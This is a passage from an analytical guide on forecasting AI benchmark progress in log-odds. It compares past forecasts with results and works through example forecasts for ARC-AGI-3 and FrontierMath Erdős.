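Using different data helps more. The programs built for the ARC contests went from about 20% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024. At that pace they would have reached 75.7% in roughly three more years. A linear trend in log-odds gives almost the same estimate as one in percentages, because the scores are in the middle of the logistic curve. The comparison is only rough because the hidden tasks differed.

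### Using the general pace

When a test has only one score, or its score has just jumped, a forecaster can use the pace of progress on other tests, for example through Ho and colleagues' ability scale. At the faster pace they report since April 2024, the score on a benchmark with a slope of 3 rises by about 2.1 log-odds units a year. The table applies that rule to four benchmarks from the AI Digest survey, starting from their scores at the beginning of 2025.

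| Benchmark | Starting score | General pace | General pace with a lower ceiling | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 71% | 49% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 95% | 82% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 81% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 72% | – | 60% | 72.6% |

Without any adjustment for ceilings, the rule is almost exactly right on Cybench and OSWorld, and much too high on the other two. It misses by about 0.7 log-odds units on average, compared with about 0.5 for the survey's median forecast, so the survey did somewhat better, at least on these four questions.

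Faulty tasks may explain most of the two large misses. Epoch AI later corrected or removed about 43% of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers. If models could not get credit for any of those problems in 2025, the highest possible score was 57%, and extrapolating at the general pace with that ceiling gives a forecast of 49%. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's audit implies a ceiling of about 84%, which gives a forecast of 82%. Both ceilings are the lowest plausible values, because models surely got credit for some of the faulty problems.

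These matches are weaker evidence for the method than they appear. A forecaster in January 2025 could have used the general idea but not these numbers, because Ho and colleagues had not yet published their scale when the survey opened, and both audits came out in 2026. The slope is also a guess. With a slope of 2, the forecast falls to 68% for Cybench and 56% for OSWorld, about as far off as the survey's medians.

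The FrontierMath starting score was probably too high as well. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test, while o3's highest score in Epoch AI's tests was about 18.7%. Since the question used Epoch AI's score for the final result, part of the year's progress only made up that difference.

### Why judgment lagged

A low score on a benchmark already reflects how hard its tasks are, and scores on a hard benchmark can still rise quickly. Some forecasters, such as those who expected low scores on Cybench, also treated the difficulty as a reason to expect slow progress, which counted it twice.

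Forecasters who argue from a benchmark's difficulty make a better case when they name something that models lack. Cautious forecasters on OSWorld did this when they argued that the tasks required working with images, which is difficult for language models. According to Epoch AI, much of OSWorld can be done without a graphical interface, though probably few people knew this at the time. Looking at how a model could solve ten or twenty of the tasks would have been more useful than a general opinion about images.

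Todd's habit of choosing figures halfway between the old trend and the new one was defensible at first. Suppose a test with a slope of 3 stands at 10%. After a year, the old pace gives 24%, the new pace gives 47%, and the halfway pace gives 35%. If a forecaster can't tell which pace will hold, 35% is a sensible central forecast, and it limits the error either way. The halfway pace becomes a problem when the forecaster keeps using it after another six months of progress at the new pace. It also makes many forecasts wrong in the same direction at once. The survey's medians for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified are almost exactly what the old pace would give, 61% and 88%, though that could be a coincidence.

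Todd also mistook a rise from 2% to 4% for a small gain. In log-odds it is 0.7 units, nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, which is 0.8. A rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives a forecast of 10% three years later, while adding 0.7 log-odds units a year gives 26%.

In August 2025, for example, when the best FrontierMath score was about 25%, he predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. In log-odds, that is a rise of about 0.3 units a year until the end of 2026 and more than one unit a year after that. He doesn't explain why progress should become four times as fast in 2027. Converting the forecasts to log-odds would have revealed the mismatch before any new results came in.

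Some forecasters expected benchmark scores to rise slowly, whatever scale they used, because they expected slow growth in spending and slow improvement in algorithms. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the 2022 tournament's forecasts with the values that Epoch AI used in a model of AI progress. For annual growth in spending on the largest training runs, Epoch AI used 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters predicted 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%. For algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same performance from less computation, Epoch AI used about 1.6-fold to 4.5-fold a year, and the superforecasters predicted 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold.

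Even people who know the trend well can underestimate it. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that its author's mid-January 2026 forecast of METR's 50% time horizon seemed clearly too low by early March.

### Where trends and S-curves gave too much

Forecasters who relied on the S-curve made the opposite mistake on SWE-bench Verified. They assumed that the ceiling was known and that nothing unusual would happen near it, but neither assumption was safe on this benchmark.

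Epoch AI's analysis of the survey describes another forecast that was too high. Its author expected the top FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025 and thought 75% was reasonable, which is what a model would score if it solved everything except the research-level problems. Simulations of benchmark progress, based on the little data available, also supported a high figure. In hindsight, the author thinks the difficulty levels were a poor guide to which problems AI can solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument. The author also thinks o3 influenced the forecast too much. The survey had the same problem to a lesser degree. Before o3's release, its median forecast was around 30% below the final score, and afterwards it was around 10% above.

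A few people forecast scores above 1.82 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, although 1.82 is the average of the tasks' estimated maximum scores. They had apparently extended the trend without checking the highest possible score.

The Forecasting Research Institute published one extrapolation before the outcome was known, on a test where models performed far above the floor. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, where lower is better, to measure how well language models predict real events. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, while models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended that trend to estimate that models would catch up in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

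The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. If its conclusion is right, the trend line predicted parity a few months too late, which is very accurate. But the superforecasters had last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how well they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that a new round of human forecasts would fix this only temporarily, because those forecasts would also become outdated. Good Judgment, which provides superforecasts to clients, says it has not seen models match its forecasters in that work, though it admits the sample is small. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection about old forecasts is fair.

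### How much weight to give each

Extrapolation in log-odds deserves the most weight when a test has at least three or four scores clearly above the floor, all measured under similar conditions, and the target date is within about a year. Even then, it needs a realistic ceiling on the score, which the line through the early FrontierMath Tier 4 scores lacked.

When a test has only one or two scores, or has just had a jump, the general pace of progress is a better guide than the test's own slope. It doesn't show when the next jump will come, and the forecasters in 2021 couldn't predict that either. Human judgment helps most when it adds a fact that the scores don't contain, such as a list of broken tasks, a tool that the usual harness lacks, or a new training method that has already worked on a similar test. An expert who predicts a score well below the trend only because the test is hard hasn't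 added such a fact, so I would change the forecast very little.

Participants in the AI Digest survey also seem to have judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. But these are only five results from a single year, and the 2021 contest's ranges for MATH and MMLU were much too narrow. A line through two or three scores doesn't provide a range that allows for a break in the trend, so a forecaster has to get one from judgment or from the record of past jumps.

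The median of several people's forecasts is a safer choice than the most impressive individual's forecast. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median helped far more than picking the right group would have, because the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

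## A forecast worked from start to finish

ARC-AGI-3 went from almost zero to a high score within six months, so we can use it to test the whole procedure against a known result. FrontierMath Erdős still has a low official score and requires more judgment to forecast, because nobody knows how many of its problems anyone can solve.

### ARC-AGI-3, starting in March 2026

The question is what the highest score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games will be, counting only scores that ARC Prize measures with the standard harness and publishes by 5 September 2026.

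The forecast question has to specify the harness. ARC Prize measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 with the standard harness, while Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for the same model with the company's own software.

The starting score is 0.50%, or −5.3 in log-odds. If each game has five levels, that is equivalent to finishing the first level of about four of the 55 games as efficiently as a person. Finishing two more such levels would have raised the score to 0.75%, and two fewer would have lowered it to 0.25%, so luck alone could move the starting point by about half a log-odds unit. The scoring rule also squares efficiency, which adds more error.

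A single score doesn't show a trend, so a forecaster has to estimate the pace of progress from other tests. In March 2026, with about 5.3 months to go, a forecaster could have chosen from at least three such tests.

| Source of the pace | Log-odds units a month | Forecast for early September |
|---|---|---|
| General AI progress since April 2024, with a slope of 3 | 0.17 | 1.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 to January 2026 | 0.36 | 3.2% |
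| ARC-AGI-2, May 2025 to February 2026 | 0.58 | 9.8% |

ARC-AGI-2 is the most similar benchmark, with the same organisers and the same companies competing. Its best score rose from 3.0% to 84.6% in about nine months, which is 5.2 log-odds units, or 0.58 a month. At that rate, the starting score would rise by 3.1 units over 5.3 months, which gives a central forecast of about 10%.

Next, we estimate how far off that forecast could be. If the true pace is a third faster or slower, the forecast moves by about one unit, and chance variation in the starting score adds about half a unit. Together these give a standard deviation of about 1.1 units, which we round up to 1.2 to allow for the scoring rule.

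A break in the trend needs its own probability. A 20% chance of a break each year works out to about 9% over 5.3 months, which rounds to 10%. The sizes of the possible breaks and their relative chances come from the earlier example that mixed cases with and without a break.

| Case | Probability | Central forecast | Chance of at least 62.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 90% | 9.8% | 1% |
| Break of 1 unit | 5% | 23% | 7% |
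| Break of 2 units | 3% | 45% | 27% |
| Break of 3.5 units | 2% | 78% | 74% |
| All cases together | 100% | 11% | 4% |

The full forecast has a median of 11%. It gives a 50% chance of a score between 5% and 23%, and a 90% chance of one between 1.6% and 56%.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, just above that range and at about the 96th percentile of the forecast. The best score had risen by 5.8 log-odds units, at 1.1 a month, nearly twice the pace on ARC-AGI-2. Without the chance of a break, the forecast would have put the probability of a score this high at about 1%. Including that chance roughly tripled the probability. The score was still a surprise, but one result can't show whether the forecast was too cautious or just unlucky.

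### How much hindsight helped

Even this forecast had help from hindsight. The example uses ARC-AGI-3 because its score jumped, and the 20% chance of a break comes from a group of recent jumps that includes ARC-AGI-3's own. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of pace. The chance of a score of 62.7% or more would have been about 1% with FrontierMath Tier 4's pace and about 0.3% with the general pace. ARC-AGI-2's pace was a sensible choice in March, but a cautious forecaster could have argued that games without instructions are too different from static puzzles.

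The forecast would have looked better if the question had closed five days earlier, on 31 August. The answer would then have been 30.16%, at about the 83rd percentile of the forecast. Astra's release during those five days raised the answer by more than 30 percentage points.

Updating the forecast would have helped only late in the period. On about 1 June the best score was 1.5%, slightly below the 1.8% that the ARC-AGI-2 pace implied. Continuing at that pace from 1.5% gives 8% for September, which is further from the result than the original forecast was. Continuing at the same pace from the 30.16% that Opus 5 reached on 24 July gives 49% for September.

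In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the model a "meaningful step change". But on the standard harness, the fastest rise came before Astra. The best score gained about 1.9 log-odds units a month from the start of June to 24 July, then about 1.0 a month until Astra. A forecaster who waited for someone to announce a step change would therefore have reacted too late. Kamradt may have had the other harness in mind, or how few actions Astra needed. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

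### FrontierMath Erdős: the starting point

The example forecast is for the highest official score on FrontierMath Erdős by any AI system released by the end of 2027, with spending limited to $300 per conjecture. That deadline is about a year after the latest results.

The starting score is 3%, from the two problems Astra solved in the official run of September 2026. Those two solutions were probably not luck, since Epoch AI reports that Astra solved them on all ten of its attempts.

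A third solution almost counted in the official run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated its costs using the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra disproved a conjecture from 1931 within a budget that appeared to be $300 but was really $405. Epoch AI removed that solution from the score, which would otherwise have been 4%.

This shows how sensitive the score is to price. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra. At that discount, a solution that cost $363 in September would cost $290 and fit the budget. The same article finds that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra on a general index at about 15% of the cost per task. If that also held for these conjectures, even GPT-6 Astra's most expensive solution would cost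 about $208 instead of $1,384. The official score can therefore rise even if models get no better at mathematics.

The number of conjectures solved by anyone is much higher, at 17 of the 68 on Epoch AI's list of 29 October. Astra solved five of them, and people and other systems solved the 12 others within about two months, although Astra had failed on all 12. Before the benchmark, Thomas Bloom, who chose the conjectures, estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

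### A ceiling nobody knows

On a test with known answers, a forecaster can start from a ceiling of 100% and lower it for faulty tasks. The ceiling is harder to estimate for open conjectures, because no one knows how many can be solved. Some of the 68 may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, and others may need ideas that no one will have for decades. Accepting disproofs as well as proofs raises the ceiling, because a model can then solve a false conjecture by disproving it. In another Epoch AI benchmark of open problems, a model has to find a particular mathematical object, which may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of those problems have no solution of that kind.

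The next table projects Astra's score over the 16 months to the end of 2027, using two rates of progress and three guesses at how many of the conjectures AI systems can solve at all.

| Conjectures within reach | General pace (0.17 a month) | Tier 4 pace to May 2026 (0.3 a month) |
|---|---|---|
| All 68 | 32% | 79% |
| 34 | 25% | 44% |
| 20 | 19% | 27% |

At the faster pace, the guess about the ceiling changes the forecast by more than 50 points, and Astra's score gives almost no evidence about which guess is right. The 17 solved conjectures show that the ceiling is at least 25%, but there is no similar evidence for a maximum. Astra's repeated failures don't set one, since others soon solved 12 of the conjectures it had missed.

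The broader record on open problems supports the slower pace, but only roughly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) describes a database in which AI attempts on Erdős problems succeeded 1% to 2% of the time, mostly on the easier ones. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model tried about 4,000 open problems and produced 372 families of related results, a success rate of about 9%. A rise from 1.5% in January to 9% in October is about 0.2 log-odds units a month. But the two sets of problems differ, and OpenAI's figure includes results without a Lean proof.

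Some of the conjectures are related, which widens the range of plausible scores. Three of the 68 concern the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. Proving whether the answer is five, six or seven would settle all three. Seven others concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Epoch AI would be surprised if one idea solved all seven, but that would raise the score by 10 points.

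### Solutions that future models may have read

Later models may have learned the 17 known solutions in training, so a forecaster needs one estimate for those 17 conjectures and another for the 51 that were still open on 29 October.

A model that has read a proof may still be unable to write it in Lean within the budget. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, $300 buys at most 7.5 million tokens. If a line of Lean takes about ten tokens, that is at most 750,000 lines. The Lean proof on the unit distance problem, which is not one of the 68, has 1.2 million. Most proofs are probably much shorter, but a few of the known solutions may be too long for the budget.

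### The forecast for the end of 2027

The forecast uses four cases. The first allows for the proofs being long or Epoch AI running few tests under the original rules. The second assumes that most of the easier conjectures have already been solved. The third assumes that the best system solves 12 of the 51 open conjectures, or 24%. That is close to the share of the whole set that people and AI systems solved in the first two months. The 51 are harder, but the systems will be better and have more time to improve. The fourth adds a break of 1.5 log-odds units to the third, which raises the share solved from 24% to about 58%.

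| Case | Probability | Solved, of the 17 | Solved, of the 51 | Central score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget or testing holds the score down | 10% | 5 | 1 | 9% |
| The remaining conjectures are much harder | 25% | 11 | 3 | 21% |
| Progress continues | 40% | 14 | 12 | 38% |
| A break arrives | 25% | 16 | 30 | 68% |

The 25% probability of a break comes from applying the earlier rate of 20% a year to 16 months. The other probabilities and the number of problems solved in each case are judgments. Each case also needs a spread around its central score. A standard deviation of 0.5 log-odds units seems reasonable for the first three cases, and one unit for the break, because its size is harder to guess.

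| Percentile | Score | Conjectures solved |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 8% | 6 |
| 25th | 21% | 14 |
| 50th (median) | 34% | 23 |
| 75th | 51% | 35 |
| 95th | 83% | 56 |

The chance of scoring at least 25% is about two in three. The chance of at least 50% is about one in four, and of at least 90% about 2%. The median doesn't depend much on the split between the second and third cases. Swapping their probabilities lowers it from 34% to 30%.

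In the third case, more than half of the solved conjectures are ones that someone had already solved by October 2026. A forecaster who cares about new mathematics should look only at the 51 that were still open then. The central scores on those are 2%, 6%, 24% and 59% in the four cases.

### What should change the forecast

The most useful new evidence would be an official score for a stronger model that finished training before October 2026, because that model could not have learned most of the known solutions. Suppose such a model solves eight conjectures, and that this result is four times as likely in the last two cases as in the first two. The combined probability of the last two then rises from 65% to 88%, and the median forecast rises from 34% to 42%.

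The forecast should also rise if people or AI systems keep solving more of the 51 open conjectures, especially with models that anyone can use. Further price cuts would also raise it, as would additions to Lean's mathematical library, which would shorten some proofs. A new method for Sidon sets would raise it more than an isolated solution.

The forecast should fall if half a year passes without a solution to any of the 51, or if models trained on the known solutions still can't reproduce them within $300. It should also fall if companies keep their best mathematical models unreleased, because the question counts only released systems. If Epoch AI raises the budget, published scores may go up without changing the answer to this question.

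Large totals of solved problems should change the forecast very little. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers' AI agents reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. Many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and some agents had proved misstated versions of the questions. Misstatements could also affect FrontierMath Erdős, because Epoch AI used AI to write 18 of its formal statements. Bloom reviewed them, but a sudden cheap solution to one of the 18 would still be a reason to check the statement before raising the forecast.

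### Checklist

| Step | Commonest error |
|---|---|
| State the version, tasks, scoring rule, harness, budget, tester and dates | Comparing scores from different harnesses |
| Work out how uncertain the starting score is | Treating one or two successes as a precise rate |
| Estimate the ceiling | Taking what current models fail at as the limit |
| Choose a pace in log-odds, from similar tests if necessary | Extending the pace of a recent jump |
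| Add a chance of a break | Leaving it out because nobody can say what would cause it |
| Compare the result with expert forecasts | Lowering the forecast only because experts call the tasks hard |
| Write down the whole distribution | Giving a range too narrow to include a jump |
| Update when new scores or prices appear | Waiting until the evidence for a new trend is conclusive |
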